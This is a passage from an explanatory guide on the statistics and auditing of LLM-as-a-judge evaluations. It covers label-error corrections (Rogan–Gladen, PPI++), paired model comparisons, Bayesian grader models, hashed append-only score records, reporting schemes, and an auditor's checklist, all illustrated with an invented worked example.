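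None of these methods accounts for mistakes in the human labels. Suppose 70% of the responses are truly correct, the judge's true sensitivity and specificity are 0.95 and 0.80, and people mislabel 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, people will mark 68% of the responses correct, and the judge will appear to have a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.72. Every method that uses the labels will then be estimating 68% instead of the true 70%, however many labels the team collects.

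If the team knows the human graders' error rates, perhaps because experts rechecked some labels, it can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the human grades: (0.68 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 70%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar correction for the judge's error rates. This correction requires the human graders and the judge to make errors independently, which is doubtful if the same confident wrong answers mislead both.

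### Choosing between the corrections

Correcting for sensitivity and specificity gave the widest interval in the table, wider even than using the human labels alone. Part of the reason is the division by J, which increases the uncertainty from 3.6 points to 4.8 before the uncertainty in the judge's error rates is included. The method also uses the labelled sample only to estimate those error rates, even though the share of those responses that were correct, 70%, is itself an estimate of the score.

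The invented numbers illustrate a general result. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that with large random samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. For right-or-wrong verdicts, no standard method can do better than PPI++ under the same assumptions. In their simulations of a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

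They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' responses. They kept 10% of the human votes as labels, fewer than 50 for each pair of chatbots, and repeated the calculation with 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Uncorrected intervals were the least reliable, and for some combinations of judge and chatbots they never contained the true win rate.

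However, the judges in this test were weak, with values of J between 0.14 and 0.46. The basic formula gives an interval about 25 points wide for the same few dozen human votes without any judge. The test is good evidence for choosing PPI++ over the other corrections, but these judges seem to have added nothing to the human votes. That fits Arawjo's advice, since the judges' ρ² was at most about 0.2.

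The Rogan–Gladen correction is preferable when the labelled sample has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the responses being scored. Suppose the team had labelled 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses to study the judge's mistakes. With the same error rates, the judge would pass 95 + 20 = 115 of the 200, or 57.5%. Prediction-powered inference would then give 71.5 − 7.5 = 64.0%, and the human labels alone would give 50%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 68.7%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested this in simulations that held the true accuracy at 50% and varied the labelled sample's accuracy from 25% to 75%. Of the methods it compared, only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased.

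The correction can also beat human labels alone if the judge is accurate and has scored many responses. The paper shows that, with unlimited scored responses and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the correction is better when the model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. With the invented judge, the correction would beat human labels alone if responses were unlimited, because the half-width would fall to 5.4 points, but 600 responses aren't enough.

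Measuring a judge's error rates on one model's responses and reusing them for another's can distort a comparison. The main judge gave the rival model 67.0%. With the error rates measured on the tested model's responses, the rival's corrected score is (0.67 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75 = 62.7%, which is 6.0 points behind the tested model. If the judge's specificity on the rival's responses is instead 0.90, the corrected score is 67.1% and the gap is 1.6 points.

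Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports much larger errors in a comparison of two open models on MMLU-Pro. On biology, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the judge and the same error rates for both models, the correction put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with an interval of 19.4 to 49.3. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's responses and 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true difference.

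In biology, J was low and differed widely between the models, which were clear warnings. In mathematics, J looked acceptable and was almost the same for both models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a difference in J as a reason to distrust a comparison, but doesn't treat similar values as proof that the comparison is safe.

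PPI++ is the best choice for a random labelled sample from the tested model. If the sample has a deliberately different mix, the team needs the Rogan–Gladen correction. The team should name the method before the run, because the five estimates in the table span 2.8 points and a team that waited could pick the highest.

### Comparing two models

Suppose an older model from the same company answers the same 600 items, and the judge marks 417 of its responses correct, or 69.5%. The newer model leads by 2.0 points. If the two sets of results were independent, their variances would add up, and the half-width of the gap would be about 5.2 points. But both models answered the same items, so the team can compare them item by item:

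| | Older model correct | Older model incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model correct | 369 | 60 |
| Newer model incorrect | 48 | 123 |

The 492 items on which both succeeded or both failed don't favour either model. Only the 108 *discordant* items do. With b = 60 and c = 48, the paired half-width is

1.96 × √[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n]

or 3.4 points. Pairing helps because the two models tend to find the same items hard, so much of the luck in choosing the items cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that it can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

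The interval for the gap still runs from −1.4 to 5.4 points, so the evaluation doesn't show which model is better. At the same rate of disagreement, the team would need about 1,700 items to reduce the half-width to 2 points. For fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted version of the paired formula.

A team that compares many models will find some false differences by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two of the 45 pairs would on average have a 95% confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero. The *Šidák correction* widens the intervals so that, for independent comparisons, there is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true difference. With 45 intervals, each needs a confidence level of 0.95 to the power 1/45, or about 99.9%.

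Pairing doesn't remove the judge's errors. If the judge is equally accurate on both models, its mistakes shrink the measured gap, since each true point of difference appears as J points. Correcting for this here, treating J as known, would change the gap from 2.0 ± 3.4 points to 2.7 ± 4.5. If the judge is more lenient with one model, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

Arawjo gives a synthetic example in which this hides a real improvement. A developer tells a system to write more plainly, which makes its feedback shorter and better by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge scores long responses higher, so it finds almost no difference (−0.08 points), even though its agreement with human scores looks excellent (intraclass correlation of 0.83). With 15 human labels per version, prediction-powered inference recovered a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

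High agreement between a judge model and people does not prevent false differences either. In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, significance tests on raw judge scores produced the most false positives when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90. This can happen because a small constant bias is easier to detect when there is little random noise. With right-or-wrong verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce a false positive 37% of the time. A corrected paired comparison requires people to label both models' responses to the same randomly chosen items.

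### Modelling graders and models together

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a single statistical model that estimates the quality of the tested models and the biases of the graders together. For scores on a scale, it can be written as

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(model) + β₃(grader, model)

Here φ (phi) is a position on a hidden continuous scale, which a set of cutpoints divides into the scores that graders give. β₀ is the overall average, β₁ is each grader's leniency, and β₂ is each tested model's quality. β₃ is any effect specific to one combination of grader and model, such as a judge's bias towards its own provider's model. With pass-or-fail verdicts, φ is the logarithm of the odds of a pass.

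The method is *Bayesian*. The researchers begin with a *prior*, a range of plausible values for each β, then use the data to update it to a *posterior*. If the model and the prior are right, a 95% *credible interval* contains the true value with 95% probability. Dubois and colleagues also suggest defining in advance which effects are too small to matter. A common threshold corresponds to about 0.18 in either direction on the log-odds scale.

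The crossed design in the invented evaluation suits this model well. In log-odds, the same-provider judge scored the tested model 0.12 higher than the outside judge did, and the rival 0.02 higher. The extra favour is therefore about 0.10, or about 10% higher odds of a pass. Suppose the judges disagreed on 45 of the tested model's responses and 23 of the rival's. A rough calculation then gives an interval from −0.03 to 0.22. The interval includes zero, so the team couldn't conclude that the judge favours its own provider's model. It also extends beyond 0.18, so they couldn't conclude that any favour is negligible.

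When an evaluation uses several people and several judge models, a hierarchical version of the model treats each grader as a member of a group, human or machine. It estimates the average leniency of each group and pulls the estimates for graders with few verdicts towards their group's average. Adding other terms can show whether certain items are harder, or whether a judge rewards longer answers.

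It can also help to explain poor agreement. In one example, human graders and judge models agreed so poorly that Krippendorff's alpha was below zero. Alpha rose substantially when the scores were simulated without each grader's average leniency, so the graders had mostly disagreed about how generous to be, not about which responses were better. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which presents the same framework, notes that such simulations avoid the cost of regrading everything.

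All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how well it does on real evaluations. If a judge is stricter than people, β₁ measures the difference but doesn't show who is right, so calling it the judge's bias assumes that the people are correct. With only two or three graders in a group, the estimated spread between them depends heavily on the prior. For a single score with one judge and a random labelled sample, prediction-powered inference is simpler and needs fewer assumptions. The Bayesian model is more useful when an evaluation has several graders and several tested models, and the team wants to know why the scores differ.

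### Errors outside the interval

An interval covers only the sources of variation included in its formula. When Verma's loosest parser scored Qwen3-8B at 54.59% on 1,319 school mathematics problems, the basic interval would have run from 51.9% to 57.3%. Taking the last number in each of the same responses instead gave 90.37%. The interval was narrow because there were many problems, and its calculation could not have shown that the parser was extracting the wrong numbers.

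Human labels can correct a judge model's errors, but not errors in the rubric that the judge and the human graders both follow. If a rubric for customer service gives too many points for brevity, both will reward short, unhelpful replies, and prediction-powered inference will produce a precise estimate of a badly defined score. The team needs people who judge the replies without the rubric, such as the customers who use them, to find this fault.

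More items don't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. With 30,000 arithmetic questions like the baker's, the half-width for a score of 71.5% would be about half a percentage point, but if she wanted a model to do her accounts, she would still have to test it on that task.

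## Keeping the score record and auditing it

The invented evaluation now involves two judge models, three human graders, two versions of the parser and five ways to estimate the score. An outsider can check the published number only if the team has kept the files behind it and linked them together. A score record could begin with a summary like this one, in which every detail is invented:

| Part of the record | Entry |
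|---|---|
| Score | 71.5% (429 of 600), evaluation version 1.0.1 |
| Earlier score | 70.0% (420 of 600), version 1.0.0, before the parser repair |
| Metric | 100 × correct ÷ 600; one attempt per item; unreadable answers count as incorrect |
| Scoring code | Commit identifier and the version number of every library |
| Tested model | Company A; exact model ID, settings and length limit |
| Parser | Version 1.0.1; 582 answers found, 18 responses cut off |
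| Main judge | Company A; exact model ID; graded on 2 and 3 November; temperature 0; reasoning off; limit of 1,024 tokens; full prompt and verdict parser attached |
| Unreadable verdicts | None in 582 |
| Judge's relation to the tested model | Same provider; the judge wrote some of the tested model's practice answers |
| Second judge | Company B; score of 69.0% |
| Rubric and grader instructions | Versions 1.1.0 and 1.0.2 |
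| Human labels | 200 separate responses, two graders each; they agreed on 180 (kappa 0.76) |
| Adjudication | A third person passed ten of the 20 disputed responses and failed ten; log attached |
| Judge's accuracy | Sensitivity 133/140, specificity 48/60 |
| Corrected score | 69.4% (PPI++) |
| 95% interval for the corrected score | 64.7% to 74.1% |

A reader can check some of these entries against each other. If the parser found 582 answers and the judge passed 429, the judge must have failed the other 153. Adding the 18 cut-off responses to the 582 answers gives the total of 600.

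A team that runs an open model on its own computers, whether as the tested model or the judge, should also record the *inference engine*, the software that runs the model. Verma cites Pape and colleagues' survey of 9,018 machine-learning papers that used locally run language models. Of the papers that released no code, only about 36% named the engine. Pape and colleagues also ran one model on GSM8K with five engines, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same, and its accuracy varied by 16.6 percentage points.

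### Linking each verdict to its response

The summary can't explain why a particular response passed, so the team also needs an entry for each response. Suppose item 412 is the baker's question and the model answered "eighteen dollars", a form that the first parser didn't recognise:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | 412, with a hash of the question's text |
| Response | File name and hash |
| Why the response ended | The model stopped on its own |
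| Parser 1.0.0 | No answer found: unrecognised form |
| Parser 1.0.1 | "eighteen dollars", characters 212 to 227 |
| Reference answer | 18, version 1.0.0 |
| Judge's input and output | File names and hashes |
| Judge's verdict | Correct, on the first attempt |
| Human review | None |
| Final verdict | Correct |
| Replaces | The version 1.0.0 entry, which stays in the file |

The character positions show where the parser found the answer. The judge's full output and its verdict need separate fields because the code that extracts the verdict from the output can also make mistakes.

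An item number alone is not enough to identify a question. *Every Eval Ever* reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, and compared the results with HELM's official records item by item. On one benchmark, Entity-Matching, the two sets of results had no questions in common, although both came from the same HELM recipe. The row order had changed in the data-processing software, so the recipe picked different examples. Hashes of the content revealed the mismatch, whereas comparing totals would only have shown that the scores differed.

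### Hashes and append-only corrections

A *file hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any length. Changing a single comma changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If the team publishes the hash of its response file, an auditor who receives the file later can recalculate the hash to check whether the file has changed.

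The hash doesn't show whether the file was altered before the hash was calculated. A team could delete some embarrassing responses first and still have a valid hash. It's best to calculate the hash as soon as the last response arrives, before grading, and give it to somebody outside the team.

The rule for changed human verdicts, adding a new entry instead of overwriting the old one, should apply to the whole record, which makes it *append-only*. *Every Eval Ever*, which runs a public database of results, follows this rule. Its maintainers leave accepted records unchanged and publish corrections and retractions separately. In the invented evaluation, the log might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

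| Entry | Change | Score | Hash of the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First result | 70.0% | None |
| 2 | Parser repaired; 12 answers recovered, nine of them correct | 71.5% | 4be1… |
| 3 | Corrected score added | 71.5%, corrected to 69.4% | c07a… |

If somebody later changed the 70.0% in entry 1, that entry's hash would no longer match the one stored in entry 2. The team could still rewrite the log and recalculate every hash undetected, unless an outsider had a copy of the latest hash.

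Corrections are for scores that their own evaluators no longer consider right, so a score doesn't necessarily need one because it differs from somebody else's. Published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B include both 63.7 and 48.8 because the evaluators used different software. The database keeps both as valid records and shows how the evaluations differed.

### What the existing schemes cover

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for teams that use judge models. The questions cover the judge's family, version, access date and settings, the structure of its prompt, and how the team calculated the final score and tested the judge. Two concern the models and prompts the team tried first and whether it reported those results. Answering these would make it harder for a team to try several judges and keep the most generous without disclosing the others.

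None of the 45 questions covers the parser that reads the verdict, a fallback rule for unreadable verdicts or a log of settled disputes. Nor do they cover whether the judge and the tested model share a provider, though readers can often work this out from the judge's family. A shorter checklist by Yang and colleagues covers the parser and the fallback rule, and includes the number of readable verdicts, the parser's success rate and the treatment of ties.

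*Every Eval Ever* provides a common file format for evaluation results, with fields for who ran the evaluation, the model, the settings, and each metric's range and direction. An optional companion file holds the prompts, responses, reference answers and scores for individual items. Few fields are required, so the database can include old results with incomplete information. However, this also means that a valid record can be of little use to an auditor.

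The format works well for separating metrics that share a name. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 when the software averages the prediction error over tokens and 8.79 when it averages the same error over words. If a record lists only "perplexity", a reader could compare the two values as if they were the same metric.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines those records with descriptions of the benchmarks and flags missing information. For ordinary benchmarks, its reproducibility check covers only temperature and maximum response length. A result passes if both settings are reported, even if nobody recorded the parser or the judge's prompt. The cards also show whether the developer or an outsider ran the evaluation. That doesn't establish how the judge is related to the tested model, since an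 independent laboratory could use the developer's own model as its judge.

The International Network's guide, published in July 2026, is closer to what an auditor needs. It recommends keeping the tested model's and the judge's logs, and recording the model version, provider, commit identifier, prompts and scoring settings. It also recommends labelling every run as a debugging, development or final run, so that an auditor can see which one produced the published score. It doesn't mention adjudication logs or judges that share a provider with the tested model.

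NIST released its draft guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The International Network's guide still links to the draft, not a final version. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to consider reporting item-level results as well as totals, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as essential for judging safety. They had a language model check full transcripts from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and found that the most common violation was incorrect charges and refunds, which the accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

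Reuel and colleagues also compare their cards with other schemes, including Inspect and STREAM, a reporting standard. They class STREAM as a partial guide to what a report should contain, with no format for the data from a run. Inspect has a format for the data but no guide to what evaluators should publish.

| Scheme | What it covers | Main gap for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| LLJ Cards | Judge, prompt, score calculation, tests of the judge | Verdict parser, fallback rule, adjudication log |
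| Every Eval Ever | Metric, settings, uncertainty, item-level results | Most fields are optional |
| Evaluation Cards | Metric, who ran the evaluation, missing information | The reproducibility check leaves out the parser and the judge |
| International Network's guide | Both sets of logs, code version, scoring settings, human check of the judge | Adjudication log, judge's relation to the tested model |
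| NIST draft | Item-level results, uncertainty, transcripts | Releasing transcripts is only an emerging practice |
| STREAM | Part of what a report should contain | No format for the run's data |
| Inspect | Prompts, responses, scores and settings | No guide to what to publish |

A team could use Inspect's logs as evidence and answer the LLJ Cards questions about its judge. It would still need to add the verdict parser, the fallback rule, the adjudication log and the judge's relation to the tested model.

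### How much evaluators publish

Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Their main findings have different denominators:

| Finding | Share | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic reproducibility field is missing | 96.5% | 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Only one party has reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
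| Scores from different organisations diverge by more than 5% | 51.9% | 94 of 181 groups of results for one metric |

In the first finding, a combination is incomplete if any required field is missing. The maximum response length was missing from 95.6% of combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. For AI agents, the check also requires the software framework, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits, and the last two were always missing. Some gaps are harmless, because a multiple-choice score based on log-probabilities doesn't depend on temperature or response length. Other settings may be missing from the collection but not from the original report, if they appeared only in a PDF. But the check doesn't cover parsers or judges, so 96.5% could also understate how many scores an outsider couldn't recompute.

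For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the collection had results from both the developer and someone else. The developers' entries contained on average 0.0% of the basic fields, compared with 16.6% for the others.

The 98.2% covers cases where nobody in the collection had provided a second result to compare with the first. The single result may still be correct.

About 900 pairs had results from more than one party, and only 7.2% of these diverged by more than 5%. The 51.9% figure is much higher, but it covers only the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported results for one metric. Many of the 900 pairs probably had no such results to compare. It would be misleading to say that half of all independently checked scores disagree.

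The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test with 50 questions, a difference of three answers exceeds it. Two organisations may have used different prompts for good reasons. The 51.9% figure is good evidence that readers shouldn't treat scores from different organisations as interchangeable, but it isn't an error rate.

The counting method also matters for records of which service or platform ran the model. In the *Every Eval Ever* database, only 2% of all results include this information, but the average share rises to 27% if each of the 31 reporting formats counts equally, regardless of size. A few large sources with poor records therefore account for much of the problem.

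### The auditor's order of work

An auditor should start with the checks that are cheap and have an exact answer, because a fault there could make the later ones pointless. For the invented evaluation, she should find roughly this:

| Step | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 1. Recompute the total | 429/600 = 71.5% |
| 2. Account for every item | 429 correct, 153 incorrect and 18 without an answer, with each item appearing once |
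| 3. Rerun the parser | The same 582 answers and 18 blanks |
| 4. Rerun the judge | A few changed verdicts, in both directions |
| 5. Substitute an outside judge | A score near 69.0% |
| 6. Have people regrade a random sample | About one verdict in ten is wrong |

A score record can have 600 entries and still be incomplete, because one item could be missing and another listed twice. The auditor should also look for empty responses. In the HELM comparison, the official records for the Pythia models on one reasoning benchmark contained only empty responses, which scored zero. When *Every Eval Ever* reran the models, the models wrote answers and scored slightly above zero. Recomputing the official score would have given zero again without revealing the fault.

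The parser should return the same answers on a second run, so even one difference means the record has the wrong code, library version or response file. Once the results match, the auditor can run her own parser and read the responses for which the two parsers return different answers.

The judge may change some verdicts even if nothing is wrong. But if the judge and its settings are the same, a change from correct to incorrect is as likely as the reverse. If 12 verdicts change, seven in one direction and five in the other, that looks like ordinary noise. If 36 change and 30 of them go from correct to incorrect, the auditor should suspect a different judge or an unrecorded setting, because chance would produce such a lopsided split less than once in 10,000 times.

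Recording the direction of disagreements is useful in other comparisons too, because a consistent difference shifts the score, while random disagreements partly cancel out. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared HELM's item-level results with those from its own evaluation software. The two sets of results agreed closely on GSM8K but less well on some other benchmarks, and in some cases one pipeline marked responses correct more often than the other.

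For the fifth step, the auditor should choose her own outside judge, because the team may have picked the second judge because of its results. If she uses company B's judge anyway, she can expect a score close to 69.0%. Suppose the main judge passed 30 responses that the outside judge failed, and failed 15 that the outside judge passed. The net difference of 15 responses accounts for the 2.5-point gap. She can read all 45 responses, ideally without knowing which judge gave which verdict.

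Those 45 responses can't show how often the main judge is wrong overall, because both judges may make the same mistake on the others. Estimating the overall error rate requires people to regrade a random sample of all the responses. These graders should see the whole prompt and response, not just the extracted answer. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards particular areas because of their race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that people who read the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

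### How many verdicts to check

If a share e of all verdicts is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen verdicts are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding no errors:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 150 verdicts, this is 2.0%. A simple approximation is 3/n. If the auditor does find errors, the limit is higher:

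| Verdicts checked | Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 150 | 1 | 3.1% |
| 150 | 3 | 5.1% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

These limits apply to a large evaluation. With only 600 responses, 150 checks cover a quarter of them, and finding no errors limits the total to ten, or 1.7%. A 2% error rate could still change the score by two points if every mistake went in the same direction, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

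The formula works only for a random sample. The auditor should draw it herself, after the team has handed over the hashes of its files. If the team chooses the 150 responses or knows in advance which ones she will check, finding no errors in them is weak evidence that the rest are correct.

In the invented evaluation, it would be suspicious if the new graders found no judge errors. The judge made 19 mistakes on the 200 labelled responses, so a sample of 150 should contain about 14. Graders who found none may have seen the judge's verdicts and agreed with them. A more plausible result would be nine wrong passes and five wrong failures. Correcting these would remove a net four passes from the sample, or 2.7 points, and give an estimated true score of about 68.8%, close to the 69.4% in the record.

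The graders can check the parser on the same sample by writing down each response's final answer before they grade it. Finding no errors would be believable here, and would put an upper bound of about 2% on the parser's error rate.

When an audit finds wrong verdicts, the team has to recalculate every result that used them, not just accuracy. Researchers at Princeton University measured whether AI agents could tell when they were likely to fail. Grading errors in τ-bench distorted the results, because an agent that was confident and right looked overconfident when the answer key was wrong. On a set of tasks without the known errors, nearly every agent did better on this measure.

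### When the files can't be public

Publishing a benchmark's questions lets developers train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. NIST's voluntary AITE programme tests models on data their developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme's first phase accepts only a limited number of models and tasks, and NIST has warned against overinterpreting the early results.

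A team with secret questions can still release part of its record:

| What the team releases | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Counts of correct, incorrect and unreadable answers | The percentage and the basic interval |
| Every verdict, by item number but without any text | Missing or repeated items, and paired comparisons between models |
| Full files for a random sample of items | The parser and the grading on that sample, and a limit on the error rate |
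| Full files for one auditor, in confidence | Everything, though the public has to trust the auditor |

For the third option, the team should first publish a hash of every item's file and let somebody else draw the sample. Otherwise it could pick its best-graded items or tidy up their files before release. The released questions are no longer secret, so the team will have to replace them in the next version.

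Hashes of very short files can reveal their contents. If a file contains only "18", anybody can hash all the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and find the match. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string, called a *salt*, to each file before hashing it, and sharing the string only with people who receive the file.

A confidential audit is the strongest option. The auditor's statement should list the steps she completed, how many verdicts changed at each step, which files she couldn't see and who paid her. Saying only that she "verified" the score is too vague, because readers couldn't tell whether she just recomputed the total or also regraded 150 responses.

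Hazardous content needs tighter limits than secret questions. If a test measures whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, a correct response may be dangerous, so releasing a random sample of responses would be a mistake. The team can publish the verdicts and reason codes without the text, and have authorised experts regrade the responses on secure computers. An open model running on those computers can serve as the outside judge. The public can still recompute the score but has to rely on the experts to check that the verdicts are accurate.

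Human graders have a right to privacy, and pseudonyms don't always protect it. For example, "G2, a children's heart surgeon in Tasmania" could identify one person. The team should describe its graders only as a group, publish how long each verdict took rather than the time of day when it was made, and remove personal details from the written reasons. Checking a grader's qualifications then requires an auditor with access to the names.

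Retired judge models cause a different problem, because nobody has the model on file any more. NFHA found this a significant difficulty in its housing evaluation and asks for documented procedures for replacing a judge. Chehbouni and colleagues ask whether a team that uses a proprietary judge also offers an open alternative. A team that runs an open judge alongside its main one can store a copy of the open model, so that auditors can rerun at least that judge years later.

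When the main judge model is no longer available, an auditor can still recompute the score from the stored verdicts, rerun the parser and have people regrade a sample. She can also read the judge's stored outputs to check that the software extracted each verdict correctly. But she can no longer test whether those outputs came from the model and settings named in the record.
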